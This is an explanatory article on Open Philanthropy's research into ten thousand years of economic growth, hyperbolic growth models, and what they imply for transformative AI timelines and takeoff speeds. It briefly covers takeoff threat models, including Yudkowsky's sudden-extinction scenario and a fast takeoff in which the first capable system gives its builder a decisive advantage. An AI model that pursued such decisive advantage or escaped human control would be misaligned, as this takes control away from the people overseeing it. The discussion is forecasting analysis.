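# Economic growth models and AI takeoff at Open Philanthropy, 2019 to 2022

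## Why did an AI funder study ten thousand years of economic growth?

Open Philanthropy was a San Francisco organisation that helped wealthy donors decide where their money would do the most good. Between 2019 and 2022 its staff wrote a series of reports on when artificial intelligence (AI) might transform the world. Part of that work examined how fast the world economy has grown since about 10,000 BCE, why the pace changed, and whether advanced AI could raise it again.

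Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to spend on reducing the risks of advanced AI, and that depended on how soon such AI might arrive. One of its researchers had put the date fairly early, with even odds by 2050. Her definition of such AI required the world economy to grow about ten times faster than it does now, and an economist could object that it has never grown that fast. The long record of past growth was an obvious place to check whether that objection was sound.

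### The funder and its decision

According to GiveWell (2017), an organisation that evaluates charities, Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had worked on AI safety since 2015 and had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion in total. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Open Philanthropy had $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety, so its guesses about when advanced AI would arrive mattered to the whole field.

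Four Open Philanthropy staff members come up repeatedly. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the organisation, ran it as chief executive and left in April 2024. Ajeya Cotra wrote the organisation's main forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. David Roodman built a statistical model of world output over the last twelve thousand years. Tom Davidson, a newer hire, examined Roodman's model and asked whether AI could cause much faster growth.

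Open Philanthropy had no common unit for comparing its causes. Its money could spare hens from cages, pay for malaria prevention or slightly lower the odds of a global catastrophe, and two people who agree on all the facts may still rank those differently. In January 2018 it proposed dividing its capital into buckets, each with its own standard of success. A "long-termist" group of buckets would probably get at least half of the capital, and its grants would be judged by their effect on the long-run future of civilisation. About 10% would go to straightforward charity, and farm animal welfare would get a substantial share. The donors behind Good Ventures kept the final say.

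AI risk was a leading candidate for the long-termist money, but the case for funding it depended heavily on when transformative AI (roughly, AI with an effect comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution) would arrive. If it is two centuries away, most of what a funder can do about it today is premature. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) had estimated a 10% or greater chance that it would arrive within 20 years. Without that belief, he wrote, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but with a lower priority. He had formed the belief through many undocumented conversations, so outsiders had little to check.

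The documents that followed were largely an attempt to put such beliefs on paper and expose them to criticism. In order:

- In early 2019 Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, announced "worldview investigations", studies of debatable beliefs that drove the choice of causes, and gave a nontrivial chance of transformative AI by 2036 as his example.
- Later in 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, in a short note for Open Philanthropy, used six historical measures of human welfare and power to show how large a change the word "transformative" was meant to convey.
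- In 2020 Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, reported that the work had been harder than expected and that the team now studied a single question, whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades.
- On June 15, 2020, Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, presented his model of world output since 10,000 BCE, whose best-fitting version runs to infinity around 2047.
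- On September 18, 2020, Cotra, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, invited comments on the long forecast she had been writing since May 2019.
- On April 23, 2021, Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, listed the finished reports, among them Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain.
- On June 17, 2021, Davidson, in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gave a plain-language account of his findings.
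- On June 25, 2021, Davidson, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, published the full argument with its appendices.
- In the same year Karnofsky drew the reports together for general readers in essays on his blog, which he later collected as Cold Takes' *Most Important Century*.
- In 2022 Cotra, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, went back over her forecast, which had given about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

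In his April 2021 review, Karnofsky named three reports on the timing of transformative AI, by Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson. He mentioned Roodman's study separately, as something that "may help inform future funding priorities". Davidson, rather than Roodman, used research on economic growth to test the AI forecast.

### What the growth work was meant to check

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system, using the human brain as one yardstick, and when someone could afford it. She marked the draft as work in progress that did not represent her employer's institutional view. For the forecast, she defined transformative AI as AI that drives the world economy to grow by about 20–30% a year. Davidson reports that she put the chance of such AI at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100.

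Davidson thought these probabilities were high for an extraordinary claim, and he looked for strong reasons to think they were too high. Economic forecasting might supply one. If there were good grounds for expecting growth of about 3% a year until 2100, then growth would not reach 20–30% this century, and transformative AI, as Cotra defined it, would not arrive. The argument doesn't depend on any view about computers, because Cotra had defined the technology by its effect on growth.

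Davidson concluded that economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century, and that on one plausible economic view, sufficiently advanced AI should cause growth that fast. The first conclusion only removes a reason to lower Cotra's numbers. The second is about how large the effect of such AI would be once built, and doesn't make any particular date more likely. Both mattered for the budget because, as he put it, the case for working on AI risk grows stronger the larger the impact and the sooner it comes.

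The dates themselves had to rest on other evidence, and Open Philanthropy's researchers disagreed about them more than it might seem. In the full report, Davidson called Cotra's figures broadly consistent with expert surveys and plausible priors. Yet his own earlier study, based on analogies with past technological developments, had given a central estimate of about 20% for human-level AI by 2100. The two used slightly different definitions, but that probably does not explain the gap between his 20% and Cotra's 80%.

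### Growth in small numbers

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It also equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, because what buyers spend becomes someone's income. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman put the population at 4 million and average income at $400 a year in 1990 dollars, for a GWP of $1.6 billion. His figure for 2019 is about $74 trillion. GWP can rise through growth in population or in average income, and for most of history it was nearly always population.

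A growth rate is the percentage by which GWP rises in a year, and the doubling time is how many years GWP takes to double at that rate. An economy of 100 that grows by 3% a year reaches 103 after one year, 134 after ten, and 200 after about 23. At 30% a year, it reaches 130 after one year, passes 200 in the third, and reaches about 1,380 after ten. Davidson calls growth above 30% a year "explosive growth". To illustrate the pace, he notes that electrification in Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950, and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

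Growth is exponential when the percentage growth rate stays the same, though people often use the word for anything that speeds up. At 3% a year, an economy grows from 100 to 200 in about 23 years, and from 200 to 400 in another 23. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage itself rises, so that the first doubling might take 40 years, the next 20 and the one after that 10. World history looks more like super-exponential growth. Ten thousand years ago, on the estimates Davidson cites, GWP took around 3,000 years to double. By Roodman's figures, the latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

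To explain why growth might speed up, economists treat output as produced from several inputs. Labour is the work people do, and capital is the stock of machines, buildings and equipment. Technology here means knowledge, such as how to make a phone, and not the phone itself. Some lists add human capital, the skills workers gain from education. An input is accumulable if its quantity rises when output rises, as capital does when firms spend part of their income on new machines.

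Roodman illustrates the consequences with a toy economy. It starts with 1 unit each of labour, capital, human capital and technology, and produces 1 unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double every input except technology. This is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles to 2. If research doubles technology as well, every worker and machine produces twice as much, and output reaches 4.

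The next generation has four times as much output to invest, so each input gains 4 units instead of 1 and goes from 2 to 6. Ordinary inputs and technology have both tripled, so output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. One more round under the same rule raises output to 1,764.

If technology stays at 1 and only the other three inputs grow, output runs 1, 2, 4, 8, doubling each generation, which is exponential growth. So growth in the toy model accelerates because technology grows along with the economy. Ideas have this effect because people can share them without using them up. Any number of farmers can use the same design for a better plough at once, though each plough works only one field at a time.

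The example overstates the case for acceleration because it assumes that labour grows with output. If the number of workers stays fixed, each extra machine adds less output than the last, because there are too few people to run them all. Since about 1880, people in rich countries have had fewer children as they have grown wealthier, so labour there no longer grows with output in the way the example assumes.

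World growth also combines two largely unrelated processes, frontier growth and catch-up growth. The frontier is the country or group of countries with the most advanced technology and the highest output per person, and economists usually use the United States to represent it. Frontier countries can raise output per person only by finding new and better ways of producing things. Poorer countries can also adopt existing methods, and this catch-up growth can be much faster.

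Suppose a rich country produces 60 and grows by 2%, while a poor one produces 40 and grows by 7% as it copies the first. World output rises from 100 to 104, or 4%, even though growth at the frontier has not sped up. Once the poor country has caught up, world growth falls back towards 2%. Davidson attributes the rise in world growth between 1900 and 1960 to catch-up of this kind.

### Two trends that disagree

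Davidson begins his main argument with the fact that output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, with the Great Depression as the only real exception. Growth in England and in Western Europe as a whole has been less regular. If the US trend holds until 2100, Americans will be roughly five times as rich as in 2021, and GWP will grow a little faster than 2% a year because of population growth and catch-up. He calls this the standard story, and he includes in it forecasts in which growth slows a good deal or rises to something like 4%.

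The other fact is that, over a much longer period, the growth rate has not been steady. The dates below come from Roodman's output series as Davidson reports it, and the doubling times are calculated from them.

| Growth of GWP per year | Years to double | First exceeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03% | about 2,300 | 5000 BCE |
| 0.3% | about 230 | 1400 |
| 3% | about 23 | shortly after 1900 |
| 30% | about 2.6 | not yet |

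The first tenfold increase took some 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the pattern continues, the next will come soon, and Davidson says that a naive extrapolation gives 30% growth within a few decades. He calls this the explosive growth story. Which story is right matters a great deal to a funder, because Cotra's kind of AI does not arrive this century under the first story, while the explosive one predicts the kind of growth she used to define it.

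One of the two facts concerns output per person in the richest country and the other concerns total output worldwide. Part of the long acceleration in total output came from faster population growth. But output per person in the United States, England and France also grew at a rising rate over the long run before that rate levelled off, so the disagreement remains when both are measured per person.

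The table also gives reason for caution about extrapolating. The second tenfold rise in growth took about a thirteenth as long as the first. If the third had shortened in the same proportion, it would have taken around 40 years and growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s, so by these dates alone the rise is some 80 years late. A smooth curve through all the data gives a later date, which is why Davidson can still speak of the coming decades. The early entries are also uncertain. Davidson allows that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE, in which case the first rise in the table comes partly from guesswork about ancient populations.

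Davidson gave some weight to both stories. He trusted the standard one more for the near future because its data are more recent and better. The further ahead he looked, the more he leaned towards the other, which draws on a longer record. The two trends alone did not make him confident that explosive growth would or would not happen by 2100, so he turned to expert opinion and to theories of why growth had sped up.

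## How did takeoff come to be measured by the growth of world output?

Before 2018, people who wrote about advanced AI mostly used "takeoff" to mean an AI system's passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had asked in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) how much ability an AI would gain by working on its own design, and he looked to human evolution for evidence. Both wrote about ability and did not need a figure for the size of the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed Bostrom's categories for the research group AI Impacts, noted that writers generally left it unclear what would count as a takeoff.

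### Christiano's two doublings

In *Takeoff speeds*, a blog post of 24 February 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed in terms of world output. He called a takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. The exact numbers are not essential, since he also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

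Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year on average, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which adds about 13% over four years. So Christiano's question is roughly whether world output will grow at six times today's rate for four years before it grows at thirty times today's rate for one year.

"Slow" is therefore a misleading word for it, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows with simple arithmetic. Suppose AI can do any work a person can, so that world output is human output plus AI output. Human output is 100, and AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 and the total from 200 to 400. In the four years before that, AI output grew from just over 1 to 100 and the total from about 100 to 200, which is slightly more than a doubling if human output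 also grew a little. The takeoff counts as slow, although AI output went from about 1% of human output to 100% in four years. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AI output was only 50. The total would have grown by much less than double in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff for two reasons. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first. And a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would raise growth and military power almost as much. The world would therefore already be changing very quickly before the most capable systems existed. He described the opposing view as one in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

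Yudkowsky rejected that description in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", in which case GWP figures would give no warning. He granted that a worse version of a powerful AI would come first, in some sense, but not that it would have nearly the same effect. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nothing like 10% of our effect on the world.

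Christiano responded to the chimpanzee comparison in his original post, arguing that usefulness should improve more steadily in AI than it did among apes because AI developers will select for it and evolution did not. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still shows that a small change in design can open up many fields at once. He also doubted that regulators and other slow institutions would let weaker AI into enough of the economy to double it. I don't think the ape comparison strongly supports either side, since it is a single case and they disagree about what it shows.

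Kokotajlo applied the test to the past, using GWP estimates mostly from the economist J. Bradford DeLong. He looked for times when output doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled over a period four times as long, and he found two. Output doubled in the 6,000 years to 4000 BC, around the start of farming, and again in the 1,000 years to 3000 BC. He was less sure of the first because the records are sparse. The three centuries after 1300 came close, but output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, and the longer doubling had already happened by 1200. Nothing later qualifies, so the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, and a fast one would have no precedent in about 5,000 years. That is some reason to expect a slow takeoff, but only if AI resembles earlier technologies, which Yudkowsky disputes.

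### From a revolution to a percentage

Open Philanthropy came to growth rates differently, because it was asking which kinds of AI mattered enough to fund. In 2016, Karnofsky began with the most significant developments in history and settled on the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he thought had changed civilisation permanently. Both seemed to him to have come largely from new technologies and ideas, which were products of applied human intelligence, so a machine that supplied intelligence might bring about a third such revolution.

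He gave a rough definition, the comparison with those revolutions, and a more detailed one that AI could meet in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
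- It could itself be the driver, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Neither definition includes a growth rate. Karnofsky wanted a term broader than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. A system that only read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might be transformative in his sense while lacking most human abilities.

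The drawback of Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI was its vagueness. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had got them used to the idea of a much smaller change. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four existing definitions, including Karnofsky's, and judged all four somewhat ambiguous. One of the others referred to economically useful work, but it set only a lower bound and didn't make clear which work counted.

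Cotra's 2020 draft replaced the comparison with a number. She told the podcast host Gus Docker (2022), in *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, that growth was roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution and roughly 1% after it, a tenfold increase. Ten times today's 2–3% is 20–30%. The factor of ten depends on which start and end dates are used. In Roodman's series, growth took five centuries to rise from 0.3% to 3%, much longer than the period most people call the industrial revolution.

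The number let Davidson test the claim against economic forecasts and the historical record. Cotra gave another advantage in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. People had kept asking whether the AI would be a single program, or whether it could have feelings or love, and defining AI by its impact made those questions unnecessary.

She conceded to Filan that the definition was not concrete. One cannot work out from a growth rate how much computing power a machine needs, so she estimated the computing power needed for a single model that would have the required effect if it were copied and used everywhere. Her benchmark was a "virtual human" that could do what a remote worker does, about as well, cheaply and quickly. She believed such a machine would be enough to multiply growth by ten, and perhaps more than enough. She therefore did not use the 20–30% figure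 to calculate her dates, which are linked to it only by that belief. Davidson's report largely examines whether the belief is reasonable.

Her definition was also conditional. She told Docker that she meant AI that would speed up growth tenfold if its makers sold it in a free market wherever it was profitable. If they kept it for military advantage instead, the growth might never appear. Davidson left this condition out when he summarised her definition. The omission matters for the check described earlier, because a sound forecast of 3% growth until 2100 would rule out AI that does raise growth tenfold, but not AI that could do so and that governments or companies held back.

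Davidson's own 30% threshold has no such condition. It refers to actual growth, whatever the cause, so a statistician could in principle determine whether the world has crossed it. All these measures can be placed on the same scale.

| Measure | Growth of GWP per year | Years to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth today | about 3% | about 23 |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | about 19% | 4 |
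| Cotra's transformative AI | 20–30% | 3.8 to 2.6 |
| Davidson's explosive growth | above 30% | under 2.6 |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 |

Cotra's and Davidson's thresholds are just above the growth rate of Christiano's first doubling and far below that of his second. But growth that climbed to 30% would count as explosive whether it took four years or forty. Only Christiano's test measures how suddenly the change comes, which was the subject of the older debate.

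None of the three measures shows who controls the AI. In Christiano's description of a fast takeoff, whoever builds the first very capable system gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Output could grow by 30% a year in that case or with thousands of competing firms. Leaving out control is a large omission for an organisation worried about the misuse or loss of control of AI, and some critics have objected to using output as a measure at all.

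The percentage did not last as the standard definition, and later definitions focused on the process that would raise output. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Cold Takes, 2021) defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", and concentrated on systems that could automate scientific and technological progress. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) used nearly the same words and added that the change would come through an explosion in research and development.

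Davidson took a similar approach to takeoff in a later report for Open Philanthropy, measuring it as the time between AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them. His best guess was that training the second would take 10,000 times as much computing power as training the first, and in the median run of his model AI went from the first to the second in three years.

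The word "transformative" is also used more loosely now. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has modelled three economic scenarios for 2030. In the most extreme one, AI has "transformative effects" and GDP grows by 15% a year. That growth would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it is still below the bottom of Cotra's range.

### A new steady rate, or an old acceleration resumed

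A tenfold jump in the growth of world output can mean two things. Growth could rise from 3% to 30% a year and stay there, much as it has stayed near 3% for a few generations. The best-known version of this step picture is the economist Robin Hanson's account of history as a series of growth modes. Alternatively, AI could restart an acceleration that went on for thousands of years and paused over the last century or so, in which case growth would pass 30% and keep rising.

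Steady and accelerating growth diverge quickly. If an economy has just reached a doubling time of 2.6 years and its growth rate then holds steady, its output is about 12 times as large after nine and a half years. If each doubling instead takes 80% as long as the one before (a figure chosen only for illustration), output doubles six times in that period, to 64 times its original size, and the next doubling takes about eight months.

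Karnofsky's 2016 argument fits the first picture. He counted two epochal events in about 10,000 years and said it would be a mistake to dismiss a third as unprecedented. By 2021 he had adopted the second picture. In the essays collected on Cold Takes, he described growth as fairly steady for a few generations but greatly accelerated over a longer span, and he used "explosion" to mean further acceleration. Roodman's model expresses the second picture mathematically.

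Christiano's view is also close to this one, because by slow takeoff he means a continuous acceleration. Smooth acceleration almost automatically passes his test, which growth fails only if doubling times shrink by roughly a factor of four from one doubling to the next. Yudkowsky holds neither view, because he expects output to stay on trend until the end.

Cotra used both the step picture and the smooth picture of growth. She took her factor of ten from the industrial revolution, as someone with the step picture would. But she told Filan that a transformative model dropped into the world of 2021 would double the economy within a couple of years, and that growth would "keep accelerating from there", which fits the smooth picture. By the time she spoke to Docker, she was presenting the two as competing interpretations of history. On the smooth interpretation, she said, growth ran above its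 trend during the industrial revolution and accelerated both before and after it.

Davidson leaned towards acceleration. He thought the feedback between ideas, output and population had probably played an important part in long-run growth. But he also reported that most papers on the subject emphasize a structural change around the industrial revolution, and he allowed that the rise in growth between 1500 and 1900 could be one slow step. He thought the steady growth since 1900 might be a temporary break in a longer acceleration, or a transition from past acceleration to a future slowdown.

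He argued that the step picture does not rule out explosive growth either, because anyone who thinks it does must explain why steps happened before but will not happen again. This is fair, but it gives a funder little help with dates. Two steps in 10,000 years, taken alone, would suggest about a 2% chance of another step per century. Anyone who accepts the step picture and expects the next step soon needs other evidence for the timing, such as evidence about AI itself.

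If the acceleration in past growth is real and resumes, a curve fitted to ten thousand years of output might predict when growth will reach 30%. The weakness of this method is that the prediction isn't based on anything about AI. Cotra pointed out to Docker that extrapolating past growth could implicitly be forecasting some other cause of faster growth, such as copying human minds onto computers.

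## What is hyperbolic growth, and who had proposed it before?

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as a power of the size already reached. Roodman fitted a curve of this kind to ten thousand years of world output, using an equation that others had already tried on world population. In 1960 three engineers used the equation to calculate when the population would become infinite, and got Friday 13 November 2026.

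### The equation and its explosion date

Let y be the size of whatever is growing, such as world output or population. The equation is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here dy/dt is the amount y gains per year, s is a positive constant that scales the growth rate, and B is the scale effect. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B. If B is 0, the rate is s at every size, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling y doubles the growth rate. If B is 0.5, doubling y raises the rate by about 41%. If B is negative, the rate falls as y gets larger.

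To get from the growth rate to y itself, first collect everything containing y on one side:

y^(−1−B) dy = s dt

Then add up both sides from time 0, when y has the value y₀, to time t:

y₀^(−B) − y^(−B) = s·B·t

Solving for y gives

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The quantity in brackets falls by the same amount, s·B, every year. When B is positive, y gets larger as the bracket gets smaller, and it passes every limit as the bracket reaches zero. The bracket is zero at the explosion date,

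t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

The solution is simpler in terms of the time left until then: y = (s·B·(t_c − t))^(−1/B). Putting this into the growth rate s·y^B cancels the s, so that the growth rate at time t is

1 / (B·(t_c − t))

With B at 1, growth is 2% a year when 50 years are left and 10% when 10 are left. If the equation is right, the date can be worked out from B and today's growth rate. At 3% growth, 33 years are left if B is 1, and 67 if B is 0.5.

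The same solution shows how doubling times shrink. For y to double, the time left must fall to 2^(−B) of what it was, so if τ years are left, the doubling takes τ·(1 − 2^(−B)) of them. The next doubling takes the same share of a smaller remainder, so it is 2^(−B) times as long. With B at 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into a finite time, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1.

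If an economy with B = 1 starts at size 1 and grows at first by 1% a year, then s = 0.01, t_c is 100 years away, and y = 100/(100 − t). The graph of this formula is a hyperbola, which gives hyperbolic growth its name. The last column shows an economy with the same start and B = 0.

| Year | Size, B = 1 | Growth rate, B = 1 | Size, B = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 1.65 |
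| 75 | 4 | 4% | 2.12 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% | 2.40 |
| 93.75 | 16 | 16% | 2.55 |
| 99 | 100 | 100% | 2.69 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 2.72 |

The exponential economy doubles every 69 years and never becomes infinite. For a while, though, it is hard to tell apart from the hyperbolic one. After 25 years, the hyperbolic economy has grown to 1.33 times its starting size and the exponential one to 1.28 times, a gap that errors in the data could easily hide. This is one reason people who wanted to estimate B used data going back thousands of years.

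Growth can also speed up forever without an explosion date. This happens if each doubling of y adds a fixed number of percentage points to the growth rate, instead of multiplying the rate by a fixed factor. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, but infinitely many doublings would still take infinite time. The demographer Ronald Lee used an equation of this kind in 1988. Past acceleration is therefore not enough to imply an explosion date, which also depends on how quickly the growth rate rises with y.

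### The forecast for Friday 13 November 2026

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) traces the idea of an accelerating history to François Meyer, who in 1947 listed upswings in human development at 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. The gaps between them shrink from 3,950 years to 1,650 to 650. Meyer borrowed from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to explain this, and Roodman calls his explanation pseudoscientific.

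Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois were the first to fit the hyperbolic equation to population. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) argued that the human growth rate might instead rise with the number of people, because people, unlike flies, communicate. They can form coalitions until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better.

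On this view, growth depends on whether people are in touch with each other. Under exponential growth, contact makes no difference, because two populations that each grow by 1% a year also grow by 1% together. But if the hyperbolic economy in the table were split into two halves with no contact, each half would start at 0.5, grow by only 0.5% a year at first, and explode after 200 years instead of 100.

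Von Foerster's group collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the equation by least squares. In the notation used here, they found B to be about 1.01 and the explosion date to be 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. Their formula gives a population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until that date, and it typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

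They offered some evidence that the date was stable. They calculated that, using the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They had to extrapolate only about 4% beyond their last observation. Applied to the past, the formula gave a population of about 200,000 a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it put the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

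The choice of day was probably a joke. The predicted date of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the margin of error covered eleven years. The policy advice seems to have been more serious. The three engineers wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, and they wanted a mechanism to hold families to slightly more than two children, which in 1960 meant halving the birth rate.

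The day has now passed. The table compares their formula with population estimates. Kremer (1993) compiled the estimates up to 1990 in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. The figures for 2025 come from NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026), which took the second figure from the United Nations.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
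| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2025 | 131 | about 8.2 |

For thirty years, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, halfway to the predicted doomsday. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, likewise puts the real population still above the prediction in 1994. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the problem at least several years earlier, because the formula requires the rate to keep rising. World population growth peaked in the 1960s, at 2.1% in 1968 by Roodman's figures and at about 2.3% in 1963 according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. In the 1980s the formula gave 2.4% a year, while the real rate was 1.8%.

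By 2019 the formula gave population growth of about 13% a year, while the actual rate was about 1%, according to the UN figures that Roodman used. Even with the explosion date moved 5.5 years later, to the end of its margin of error, the formula gives about 27 billion people for 2025. IBTimes UK reports that the UN's 2024 projections have population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then declining slightly. Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

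The formula had matched two thousand years of data to within 7% but failed within a few decades, which should count against later forecasts made the same way. Roodman accepted that the failure called for humility. He also noted that growth in total output had slowed less than growth in population. That is a reason to treat output separately, but a weaker one than it may seem, because a curve fitted to ten thousand years of output mostly follows population.

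### Why growth might rise with population

Von Foerster's group assumed that a population's growth rate rises with its size and checked the assumption against data. The economist Michael Kremer, building on Lee's work, derived this relationship from a simple model of food, people and ideas.

In Kremer's model, people use land and technology to produce output:

Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population and T is land. The exponent α, which is between 0 and 1, is the percentage by which output rises when population rises by 1%. Because land is fixed, Kremer sets T to 1. Output per person is then A·p^(α−1), which falls as population rises because more people share the same land.

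The next step is the assumption made by Thomas Malthus, that people have more surviving children whenever income is above some basic level m, until the extra mouths push income back down to m. Income per person therefore stays at m, and population is whatever the technology can feed:

p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose α is 2/3 and technology doubles. Population then rises eightfold. Eight times as many people on the same land would produce only four times as much with the old technology, and the new technology doubles that, so output also rises eightfold and output per person is unchanged. In general, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so in this example a 1% improvement in technology raises population by about 3%.

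Ideas supply the last link. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and technology grows at the rate g·p, where g stands for inventiveness per person. Combining this with the previous step, population grows at the rate

g·p / (1−α)

Multiplying by p gives dp/dt = (g/(1−α))·p², which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1 and s = g/(1−α). More people produce more ideas, ideas raise the food supply, and more food raises the population.

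Kremer argued that technological progress depends on the number of people in contact with each other, because ideas spread between countries. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire, but it can use inventions made anywhere. This was his answer to the objection that populous countries have often been poor and invented little, while small ones have been rich. He also allowed inventiveness to rise with income, but this makes little difference over the long run because income stays constant in the Malthusian world.

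A more serious worry is that inventions get harder to make as technology advances. Kremer looked at the case where each invention adds a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage. If α is 2/3, the population growth rate is then proportional to p^(2/3) instead of p. B falls from 1 to 2/3, but growth is still hyperbolic, provided that more output still brings more people.

That proviso fails once people are rich enough. Kremer's fuller model drops the assumption that population adjusts at once. Population can only grow so fast, so income begins to rise when technology improves quickly enough. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, and population growth falls without famine or overcrowding. In the fuller model, unlike the 1960 formula, growth therefore eventually stops accelerating. Davidson later made this fall in population growth central to his account of why economic growth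 sped up for ten thousand years and then levelled off in rich countries.

### Testing the idea on the long record

Kremer first compared population with its growth rate over 37 periods from a million years ago to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year, and the fitted growth rate at zero population was close to zero, as the simple model requires. Starting from the 1960 population of 3 billion, that slope alone gives an infinite population in about 2023, close to von Foerster's date. When Kremer estimated B from the data, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43 depending on the method, and 1.22 in the estimate that Roodman cites. Roodman's own estimate for output is 0.55.

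Most of the relationship's strength comes from recent centuries, but Kremer argued that it predates the industrial revolution. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year until 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. He also reported that, in regressions weighting every period equally, the relationship loses statistical significance from the decline of Rome until about 1000, and again after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

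Kremer considered a rival model in which existing technology speeds further technological growth and population has no effect. To match the long historical record, the growth rate of technology would have to rise roughly with the cube of its level. Technology had about doubled since the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold. No such increase occurred, which rules out the simple version of the model. Kremer acknowledged that the model could still fit the evidence if technology's effect on its own growth had weakened in modern times, but he thought this implausible.

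Hanson's growth modes are an alternative to the single smooth curve. In 2000 he fitted two million years of output with a sum of exponentials, each of which dominated in turn, and suggested that the next one would double output in a matter of days. Roodman remarks that an infinite series of such modes, each faster than the last, would also lead to a singularity.

### Five regions cut off by the sea

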